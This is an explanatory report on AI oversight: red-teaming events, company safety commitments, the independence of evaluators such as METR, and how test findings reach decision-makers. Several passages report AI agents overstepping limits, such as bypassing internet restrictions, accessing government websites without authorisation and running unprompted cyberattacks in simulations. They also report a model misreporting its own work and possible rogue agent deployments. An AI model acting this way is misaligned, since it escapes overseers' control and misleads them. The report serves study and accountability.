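Hackers tried a version of this at DEF CON in August 2024. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls the event less flashy and more procedural than the previous year's. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 people tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the model's safety programme ruled on proposed changes to its documentation and paid participants who proved that the public needed a warning. Unlike in 2023, a named developer had to respond to what the hackers found, though its own representatives judged the findings.

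Commercial developers have adopted parts of this approach. Most public chatbots have a button for reporting a bad answer, but users can't see whether a report changes anything. According to NIST, several leading developers also worked with the US and British testing institutes to analyse a public contest in which people tried to hijack 13 frontier models. Neither reporting buttons nor organised contests protect researchers who act without an invitation.

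Publishing a flaw can help attackers, and the usual solution of waiting for a repair works less well for AI. Software makers can often fix a flaw permanently with a patch, but retraining a model or adding a filter may only make an attack harder. A developer could use the lack of a complete repair as an excuse to stay silent indefinitely. A better compromise would be to announce promptly that a flaw exists, how serious it is and whether the repair has worked, while withholding the exact prompt. A notice that Llama's safeguards failed in Gujarati would give attackers a hint, but it would also warn every company that uses Llama to serve Gujarati speakers. Those companies need the warning because Meta can't repair copies that others have already downloaded.

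Compulsory publication may also lead companies to order easier tests to avoid embarrassment. A right to know therefore works best with a minimum standard for the tests.

### A say before anyone builds the system

Some supporters of public participation want it to begin much earlier. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023), in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, argue that companies and governments should ask the public whether a technology is needed or desirable at all. Testing cannot answer that question, because a system that monitors workers might pass every test and still be one they would reject.

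Polls are the simplest way to find out what a population thinks. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a result like the Annenberg survey's 65% would leave little doubt that a majority wanted more regulation. It would not settle whether officials, auditors or a public panel should test models.

Polls also count everyone equally, however much a system affects them. A group that makes up 1% of the population would supply about ten of those 1,000 respondents. If a chatbot harmed only that group, the harm would barely show in the results. Targeted tests and interviews are much better at finding such harms, though they can't show what the majority wants.

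Many people may not want a larger role. An organiser of one public exercise told Singh and colleagues that the public doesn't care about the details of AI design and just wants to be protected. This is a good reason not to make safety depend on volunteers, but it doesn't justify excluding people who want to take part.

A direct say is most practical when a system will serve a particular community. Parents and teachers could decide whether their school adopts an AI tutor, because they know the children and would live with the result. A frontier model affects almost everyone, so no small group has a special claim to approve or forbid it. A legislature could still require developers to consult a randomly chosen panel before training such a model and to answer the panel's objections in public.

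## Whether companies keep their voluntary promises

Self-policing depends on companies keeping promises that nobody can enforce. They have made such promises to governments since 2023, so there is now some evidence of how well they keep them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a system to check whether any of them complied.

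In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company restricts access to its model weights to staff who need it. They searched for answers in what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. A company earned a point on a question only if these documents showed that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

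The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made images and audio so that people can trace them | 92% |
| Report what their models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
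| Research social risks, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Share information about dangers with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Red-team their models, using both staff and outsiders | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest problems and teach people about AI | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The highest score, for labelling images and audio, is inflated because companies that made neither got full marks. Without that commitment, the overall average falls to about 47%. The lowest score has two values because the paper gives Palantir, a data analysis company, full marks in one place and none in another.

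Red-teaming was the first promise on the White House's list. Seven of the 16 companies showed that their own staff had tested for misuse, social harms and national security risks. Eight showed that they had used outside testers, though Stability AI was counted because it took part in the 2023 DEF CON event. Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every danger named in the promise, including models that copy themselves. Five companies published the results of adversarial tests.

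### When silence counts as failure

A company could score zero on a question either because it broke its promise or because it kept the promise but published too little about it. Adobe said it red-teamed its image generator but got no point because it didn't make clear which risks its testers looked for. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public. Some secrecy is also sensible, especially about how a company guards its weights. At least ten companies scored zero on weight security, but some of them may guard their weights well.

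The scores can also be too generous. Each point is based on a company's own account, which nobody verified, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for modest steps where a promise was vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

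The true rate of compliance could be higher or lower than 53%. The figure better reflects how much an outsider could confirm, which was only about half of what the companies had promised to earn public trust. It also can't show that the promises changed anything. For example, all 16 companies described what their models could do, but they had to do that anyway to sell the models.

### The Seoul commitments and the retreat from pausing

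The next round of promises was more precise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed that before another summit, in France in early 2025, they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Each framework would set thresholds beyond which the company considered a risk intolerable, according to the law firm Freshfields. The company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

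Many companies were late. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 had not fully kept the promise, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral. Four more companies later joined, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of the 20, including Meta and xAI, as having published a framework by late 2025. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, and the other six had published no framework.

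The most recent broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to the institute's summary, the leading companies got their best marks for sharing information and their worst for preparing for AI that could escape human control.

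These grades measure safety practice, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still get an F. The institute also campaigns for strict AI rules, and several of its reviewers share its fears. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights and leave customers to add their own controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

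The index's most important finding, which depends less on the reviewers' opinions, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made pausing depend on what their competitors did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it affected the promise that would have hurt the companies most to keep.

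A company that rewrites its framework may still comply with the Seoul commitments, because they let each company choose its own thresholds. To detect the change, a compliance study would have to compare the latest version of the framework with the first, since comparing the company's behaviour with the latest version would reveal nothing wrong.

### A launch that OpenAI gave up

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

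OpenAI held off on releasing a new model over safety concerns, announcing the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched new products. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described a trade-off between stopping a model from giving up too easily and keeping it within its instructions. The new model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its instructions, she said in a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

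In 2023 OpenAI promised to make sure its products were safe before releasing them, and in this case it kept that promise to its own disadvantage. However, OpenAI decided for itself what counted as safe, and many of the known incidents with its agents involved internal models that it never meant to release. It did act to address risks from internal models the week before, when it paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions.

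OpenAI's record that day was mixed. It apologised to Australia for failing to share early findings after its models accessed government websites without authorisation, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also published tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which carried out unprompted cyberattacks in simulations significantly more often than two older OpenAI models. The withheld model had therefore fallen short of a predecessor that was itself worse than older models in at least one respect.

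### A report that understated the danger

The second case concerns Anthropic, which had the highest grade in the index. It publishes regular risk reports and has set itself a threshold for the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

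Anthropic said in its August 2026 report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi praised the company for revealing alarming information it could have withheld, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

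METR, the non-profit evaluator, checked that part of the report using internal data that Anthropic shared. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

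Anthropic may have been mistaken rather than dishonest. METR's best estimate was that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. The August report had also described the situation in July. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

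Even an honest mistake matters here, because crossing the threshold triggers the extra precautions. Anthropic decided for itself whether it had crossed it, and the understatement made those precautions look less urgent. METR could find the problem only because Anthropic had allowed the review, though Anthropic's redactions limit how far others can check METR's conclusion. A company that allowed no outside review could have published the same understatement without anyone noticing, and it would be perverse if Anthropic's reputation suffered more than that company's.

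### Which promises companies keep

Companies seem much more likely to keep promises that cost them little. The four developers that weakened their pledges to pause kept publishing and updating their safety frameworks. A framework takes some staff time to write, whereas a pause could lose the company customers to a rival. GPT-6.1 Astra looks like an exception, but holding it back may have cost OpenAI less than it seems. OpenAI was already working on more capable models, and another incident after such a summer could have been very expensive. Customers would also have noticed the model's two faults, so OpenAI had both a commercial and an ethical reason to keep its promise.

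Companies also do better on promises whose results outsiders can see. All 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments reported what their models could do, but only two had a formal arrangement to share non-public safety information with the government. This evidence is limited because Wang and colleagues could count only what companies had disclosed. The Seoul commitments are a better test because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but eight of the 20 companies had not published a full one by late 2025, well after the deadline.

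Precise wording makes it easier to tell when a company has broken a promise. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that lagged behind GPT-4 could argue that it had nothing to do yet. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of their 480 decisions, partly because the wording was vague. The newest pledge may have the same problem. In the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others endorsed "a human-centred approach" to AI, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. It is hard to think of a product launch that would clearly violate that phrase. But precision doesn't stop a company from rewriting a promise later, as the pledges to pause showed.

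Nobody can tell from this record how much cost and observability each matter, because the most expensive promises also tend to be the hardest to observe. Some companies may also be better able to comply than others. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% in the study, compared with 41% for the other companies. But most members are large developers, while several of the other companies build few models and had little to secure or test.

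### What the Accord's first deadlines would have to show

The six companies that signed the White House Accord will probably meet its first deadline, 31 December 2026, for forming internal teams and hiring auditors. Five of the six also signed the 2023 commitments (xAI did not), and all five earned the points for both internal and external red-teaming. But only two of the five covered every listed risk, and only three published the results of adversarial tests. If all six companies announced that they had hired auditors, that would be weak evidence that self-policing works, because these companies already do similar work.

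Companies would provide better evidence by publishing details that could embarrass them. Each company could name its auditor and say how long the auditor will have, whether it can examine unreleased models, and who will read its report. If a company says only that it has hired an auditor, outsiders will again be unable to tell whether it broke its promise or just didn't report what it did. Anthropic already had a web page listing its voluntary commitments and what it had done about each, which Wang and colleagues recommended as a model for other companies.

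The minimum standards for internal controls, due a month later, will be useful if a reader can describe a model that would fail them. Under the Accord, models must not hack into systems in unintended ways, and a useful standard would set how many such intrusions, in how many test runs, would stop a launch. The companies should publish the first version so that outsiders can see whether later versions are weaker.

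The most convincing evidence would be a company delaying a release to repair a serious fault found by an auditor, but that is unlikely to happen by the end of January. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report their progress six months after making a commitment, which for the Accord would be the end of March 2027. If a signatory misses a deadline before then, the response of the White House and the other five companies will also be informative.

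## Whether evaluators can be independent of the companies they test

The six companies that signed the White House Accord will choose the auditors they have promised to hire by 31 December 2026. An evaluator depends on the developer for access to its models and time to test them, often for payment, and sometimes for permission to publish. Its findings can still be true, but this dependence gives it a reason to be lenient, and readers can rarely tell whether it has been.

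### Staying welcome

Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the most capable models they were using internally, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise. Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR's staff seldom contested redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. They sometimes left out unflattering claims that they could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on their main question.

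Each of these choices is defensible, but they all favour the companies. The option to withdraw silently is the most worrying, because a company that disliked what METR was finding could have left without readers learning that it had taken part.

The companies could not veto the report, however, and METR has published unfavorable findings about them. METR concluded from the pilot that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

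Five months later Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR's criticism had not led Anthropic to shut it out. But Anthropic's chief executive had just publicly called for embedded evaluators, so excluding the best-known one would have been awkward. A less prominent evaluator might fare worse at a company less committed to the idea, and the public would probably not hear about it.

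### Four working days

Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. They publicly answer its questions about those conditions and about conflicts of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, made such a disclosure about its work on OpenAI's Astra model. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio narrowed its tests to fit but then received only four.

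Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". A developer with a launch date loses money by waiting. If an evaluator insists on a month, the developer can find another evaluator or release without one.

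AEF-1 can't change that, since no developer has to accept its terms. METR and other evaluators, who naturally want more time, also helped write it. The disclosure is still valuable because it helps readers judge how much to trust a clean result. A four-day deadline weakens a reassuring result, but it would not have weakened evidence of a serious danger if SecureBio had found one.

Evaluators can get more time when their work isn't tied to a launch. METR designed its pilot to be repeated periodically, regardless of the companies' release schedules, and its later study of Anthropic ran for 11 weeks. But such results arrive late. METR's verdict on the models Anthropic had in mid-July wasn't published until 5 November. Periodic reviews suit questions about how a company works, but somebody still has to test each new model before release, for a minimum period that the developer can't shorten.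 Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

### Who pays the evaluator

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack the models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic concedes in the announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, but said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

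Accenture's business ties to Anthropic are probably a bigger conflict than the fee. Anthropic (2025) had announced nine months earlier that the two firms were forming a joint business group to sell AI services to large companies, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use its model Claude. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. If Faculty's evaluators found that Claude was unsafe for business use, they would damage a product that their own colleagues sell. NPR noted that the two companies' press releases did not address this.

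On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times, their minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator has no other significant business with them, and that no payment depends on what it finds. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, though nothing public suggests it fails the other two.

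METR comes much closer to meeting all three. It says that it is funded by donations and refuses money from AI companies, as well as gifts made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning that companies let it run their models for free. In a report that NPR quoted, METR disclosed that these tokens and its work on non-public models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Donors could remove part of that incentive by paying for the tokens, but they can't buy access to an unreleased model.

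Critics including David Sacks, the former White House adviser, question METR's independence for a different reason, its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field this small, and refusing payment does not remove them. METR's best answer is its published record, though some findings are better evidence of independence than others. Its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier came out shortly before the company's planned share sale, and some investors may have taken it as good news. The finding that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration is better evidence, because it reflected badly on the company whether or not one welcomes faster progress.

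### What the company may remove

METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions for its November study, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In return, METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

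Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a better reason than most companies have for secrecy, because METR is worried about a faster race. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. METR had judged the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance (METR, 2025). This time it recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

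Letting an outsider read the evidence was still useful, because without METR nobody outside Anthropic would have known that the company's public wording was more confident than its private wording. In the private version of its August report, which METR also read, Anthropic wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", meaning that AI might already have doubled the pace of the company's research. Brinsa reports that, by METR's calculation, one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

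METR's embedded staff have better terms. They can publish assessments without prior approval, and CNA reports that Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But so far METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish freely, while those in the lowest, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

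Anthropic compares the arrangement to the bank examiners whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because banks must admit their examiners, while Anthropic decides which evaluators to admit and in which tier. The arrangement would be closer to bank examination if a government body with suitable security clearance could read the unredacted report and state publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. Rival developers would learn nothing from that statement, and readers would no longer have to rely on one evaluator's word.

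### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

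The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both may be partly true. The researchers could have broken a rule that OpenAI applied in good faith, and that rule could still make it too risky for staff to help an evaluator. Either way, an employee who watched three colleagues lose their jobs will probably think harder before answering an evaluator's question. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. That instruction is sensible, but an employer can withdraw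 it.

Whistleblower law offers limited help to employees who want to report concerns to an outside evaluator such as METR. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many safety researchers. But it protects only reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate the problem, and METR is none of these. An older California law protects employees generally when they report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a supervisor, but it does not cover reports to METR either.

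The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would create federal protection for people, including contractors, who report concerns to officials, Congress or their own employer. The European Union's whistleblower directive also covers contractors, but it is broader because it protects people who go public in some circumstances.

An employee who tells METR that a risk report leaves something out may have no protection under the California laws, even if telling the Attorney General the same thing would have been protected. Legislators could fix this by extending the protection to employees who report to accredited evaluators. Legislators would have to let companies keep some secrets, such as the details of model weights, but an evaluator with employee-level access would already know many of them.

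### Enron's auditor and the rating agencies

Evaluators in older industries have faced the same pressures, and some gave way. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Enron's fees made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled the account needed them. Accenture is also far too large to need Anthropic's money, so any check on its independence should look at whether the pay and promotion of Faculty's evaluators depend in any way on keeping Anthropic happy.

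The policy analyst Keller Scholl thinks credit-rating agencies are an even closer parallel. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundles. If one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that independent verification organizations would behave as the rating agencies did. The government had certified the rating agencies too. Their penalties came about a decade later and never threatened their survival, while an agency that refused to give top ratings would have lost its customers at once.

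Supporters of licensed verifiers, such as Andrew Freedman of Fathom, reply that the government could revoke a lax verifier's licence. Andersen's example gives this some support, since its clients left it after Enron. Scholl answers that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms, because so few are left, and that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined just $745,000. A regulator would be at least as reluctant to close an AI evaluator, since only a handful are qualified.

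The small number of AI developers makes it even harder for evaluators to stay independent. A verifier with six possible clients loses a sixth of its market when one of them leaves, whereas a rating agency that offended one bank had many others to serve.

One proposed remedy for the rating agencies was to assign them to banks at random, so that a bank could not shop for a lenient one. Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make private verifiers improve their methods. He is right if verifiers can compete only for clients. But whoever assigns the work could make them compete on accuracy, by giving more work or better pay to those whose findings hold up when someone else checks them. Economists have tried a very similar scheme with factories.

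### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 of these factories, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half the factories, picked at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

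- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that was high enough to cover real measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely factories differ). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

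Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully on the factories assigned to them but kept submitting false readings for the factories that had hired them. Their honesty depended on who chose and paid them, so finding auditors of good character is unlikely to solve the problem.

The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI too, since it isn't specific to pollution. Many Gujarat audits were too cheap to pay for proper measurements, just as four days is too short for a proper AI evaluation, and in both cases the client set the terms.

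Back-checking carries over to AI less well. A second evaluator can rerun a benchmark on the same version of a model, or confirm that the filter described in an audit is the one customers get, much as a second engineer can test the same chimney and expect a similar number. A judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer is much harder to back-check, because two good teams could disagree and nobody would know which was right. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from evaluations beyond the specific settings tested. An auditor paid for agreeing with the back-check might also avoid unusual tests, which are the ones most likely to find something new.

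Gujarat's regulator could also fine a factory, close it, or have its water and electricity cut off. The factories cleaned up because a truthful report might lead to these penalties. No American authority has to act on an AI audit, so truthful reports might change developers' behaviour much less. The experiment also tested its changes as a package, so nobody knows how well random assignment would have worked without the back-checks.

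### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Pressure it removes | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund that selects and pays evaluators | The evaluator no longer needs to please the company to earn its fee | The company still controls access, and can stop contributing |
| Assignment by the state | The company can't shop for a lenient evaluator or dismiss a harsh one | Officials could favour an evaluator for political reasons |
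| Cooling-off periods | Evaluators can't use an audit to win a job at the company | They shrink an already small pool of experts |
| Several evaluators at once | One evaluator can't easily hide or overlook a problem | The company may choose all of them |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the evaluators, and rotate them between companies after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference. The companies can afford this. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the largest of these contributions, though not all of it will be fees. The proposal's weakness is that the fund would start with the Frontier Model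 Forum, whose members are the companies under evaluation. If they could cut their contributions after a bad report, the fund would depend on them almost as much as a single auditor does, so the payments should be fixed several years in advance or required by law.

Of the four options, having the state assign evaluators is closest to what worked in Gujarat. It is also the only one that could guarantee access, because a law that assigns an evaluator to a company can also require the company to give that evaluator access. But officials might send a friendly evaluator to a favoured company and a hostile one to its rival. A public lottery among accredited evaluators with no conflict of interest would make that difficult. With six companies and perhaps as few evaluators, each draw would have few candidates, but companies would still be unable to pick their own evaluators.

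Cooling-off periods address a narrower problem. California's new auditor law lets an auditor take a job at the audited company as soon as the work ends. A one-year wait would make that prospect less tempting. It would also restrict a young researcher's choice of employers for a year, in a field with few of them, so the evaluator would have to pay well enough to compensate. A wait wouldn't remove the financial interest of former employees who still hold shares. Koivula and Tlaie point out that staff who leave AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time, so a person could satisfy the waiting period and still profit from a favourable report.

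Using several evaluators is the easiest remedy to start now. Anthropic expects developers to work with more than one, and its agreement with Accenture is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. If three evaluators each had a 30% chance of missing a flaw, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. If they all had the same four days and used the same tests, their mistakes would overlap heavily, and the chance of all three missing it could stay close to 30%. The benefit therefore depends on giving the evaluators different methods, separate funding and their own right to publish. METR and Accenture differ in all three, and Anthropic could ask each to repeat a sample of the other's tests and publish any disagreement.

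## Who must act when a test finds a danger

Even an independent evaluator can only report what it finds. Testers rarely have the power to repair the model or delay its release, so the danger remains until someone who does hears about it and acts.

### From the tester to the person who can delay a launch

At a large developer, a finding usually passes through several people. A tester gets a dangerous answer and writes it up. A team leader judges whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. A product manager decides whether engineers should work on it before the launch, and an executive or a committee decides whether to launch. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses new models and their safeguards, but it only makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

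A finding can get lost at any step between the tester and the executive. A chatbot can respond differently to the same prompt, so the tester may fail to reproduce the dangerous answer. A team leader who wants to avoid a fight with the engineers may call the flaw moderate. The engineers may block the one prompt in the report and leave the flaw in place. The one-line summary that the executive reads may not mention that the testers had only four days.

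Sometimes the people in charge don't welcome the findings they receive. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed AI systems or worked closely with red-teamers. They included company employees, outside contractors, university researchers and a product manager, and more than half had under a year's experience. Eleven said red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it began just before release. Ren and colleagues call red-teaming done this late "the last pass", a final check on an otherwise finished product.

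A serious finding at that stage means expensive rework, which managers resist. One contractor said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another contractor's team was testing weather-prediction software and found a way to pause the sensors connected to it. Managers ordered the team to stop attacking, although the defenders could not repair the weakness. A better reporting form would not have helped in either case. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development to find flaws while they are still cheap to fix.

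Some organisations tested only for what a regulator would check. One expert helped test a government chatbot by writing prompts to see whether it would repeat any of the 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms on a list. An engineer at an online retailer said her company did not want to be the least compliant in the industry but would "aim to be the second least". If a tester at such a company finds a danger that isn't on the regulator's list, nobody may be responsible for dealing with it.

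Interviews with 17 people, some of whom recruited each other, can't show how common these problems are, and developers outside China work under different rules. But the pressures the interviewees described also exist elsewhere. Outside evaluators of American frontier models also arrive shortly before launch, as SecureBio did. Rank matters too. In one project that Ren and colleagues describe, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, who probably won most of the arguments about severity.

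### What computer security expects of each side

Computer security partly solves this problem by settling everyone's duties before a test begins. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming should do the same. The testers and the organisation whose system they will attack agree on "rules of engagement", which set out what the testers may attack, what kind of attacker they should imitate, and when each side must disclose or repair a flaw. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming, none of which reported this planning stage.

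The red team has to stay within the agreed limits, demonstrate any flaw it finds, argue fairly for how serious it is and disclose it responsibly. The host has to protect good-faith testers from legal action, work with them on a fix and implement it. It should also let them publish after a grace period.

The two sides must also agree who will warn other organisations with the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues describe what can happen otherwise. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data, and OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same one.

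Sinha and colleagues do not list a duty to retest, which is a significant gap. If the report on the chatbot that answers misspelt nerve-agent requests lists three misspellings, an engineer can block only those three and believe the problem is fixed. The host should test the repair and then invite the original testers back, because they are the most likely to try other misspellings.

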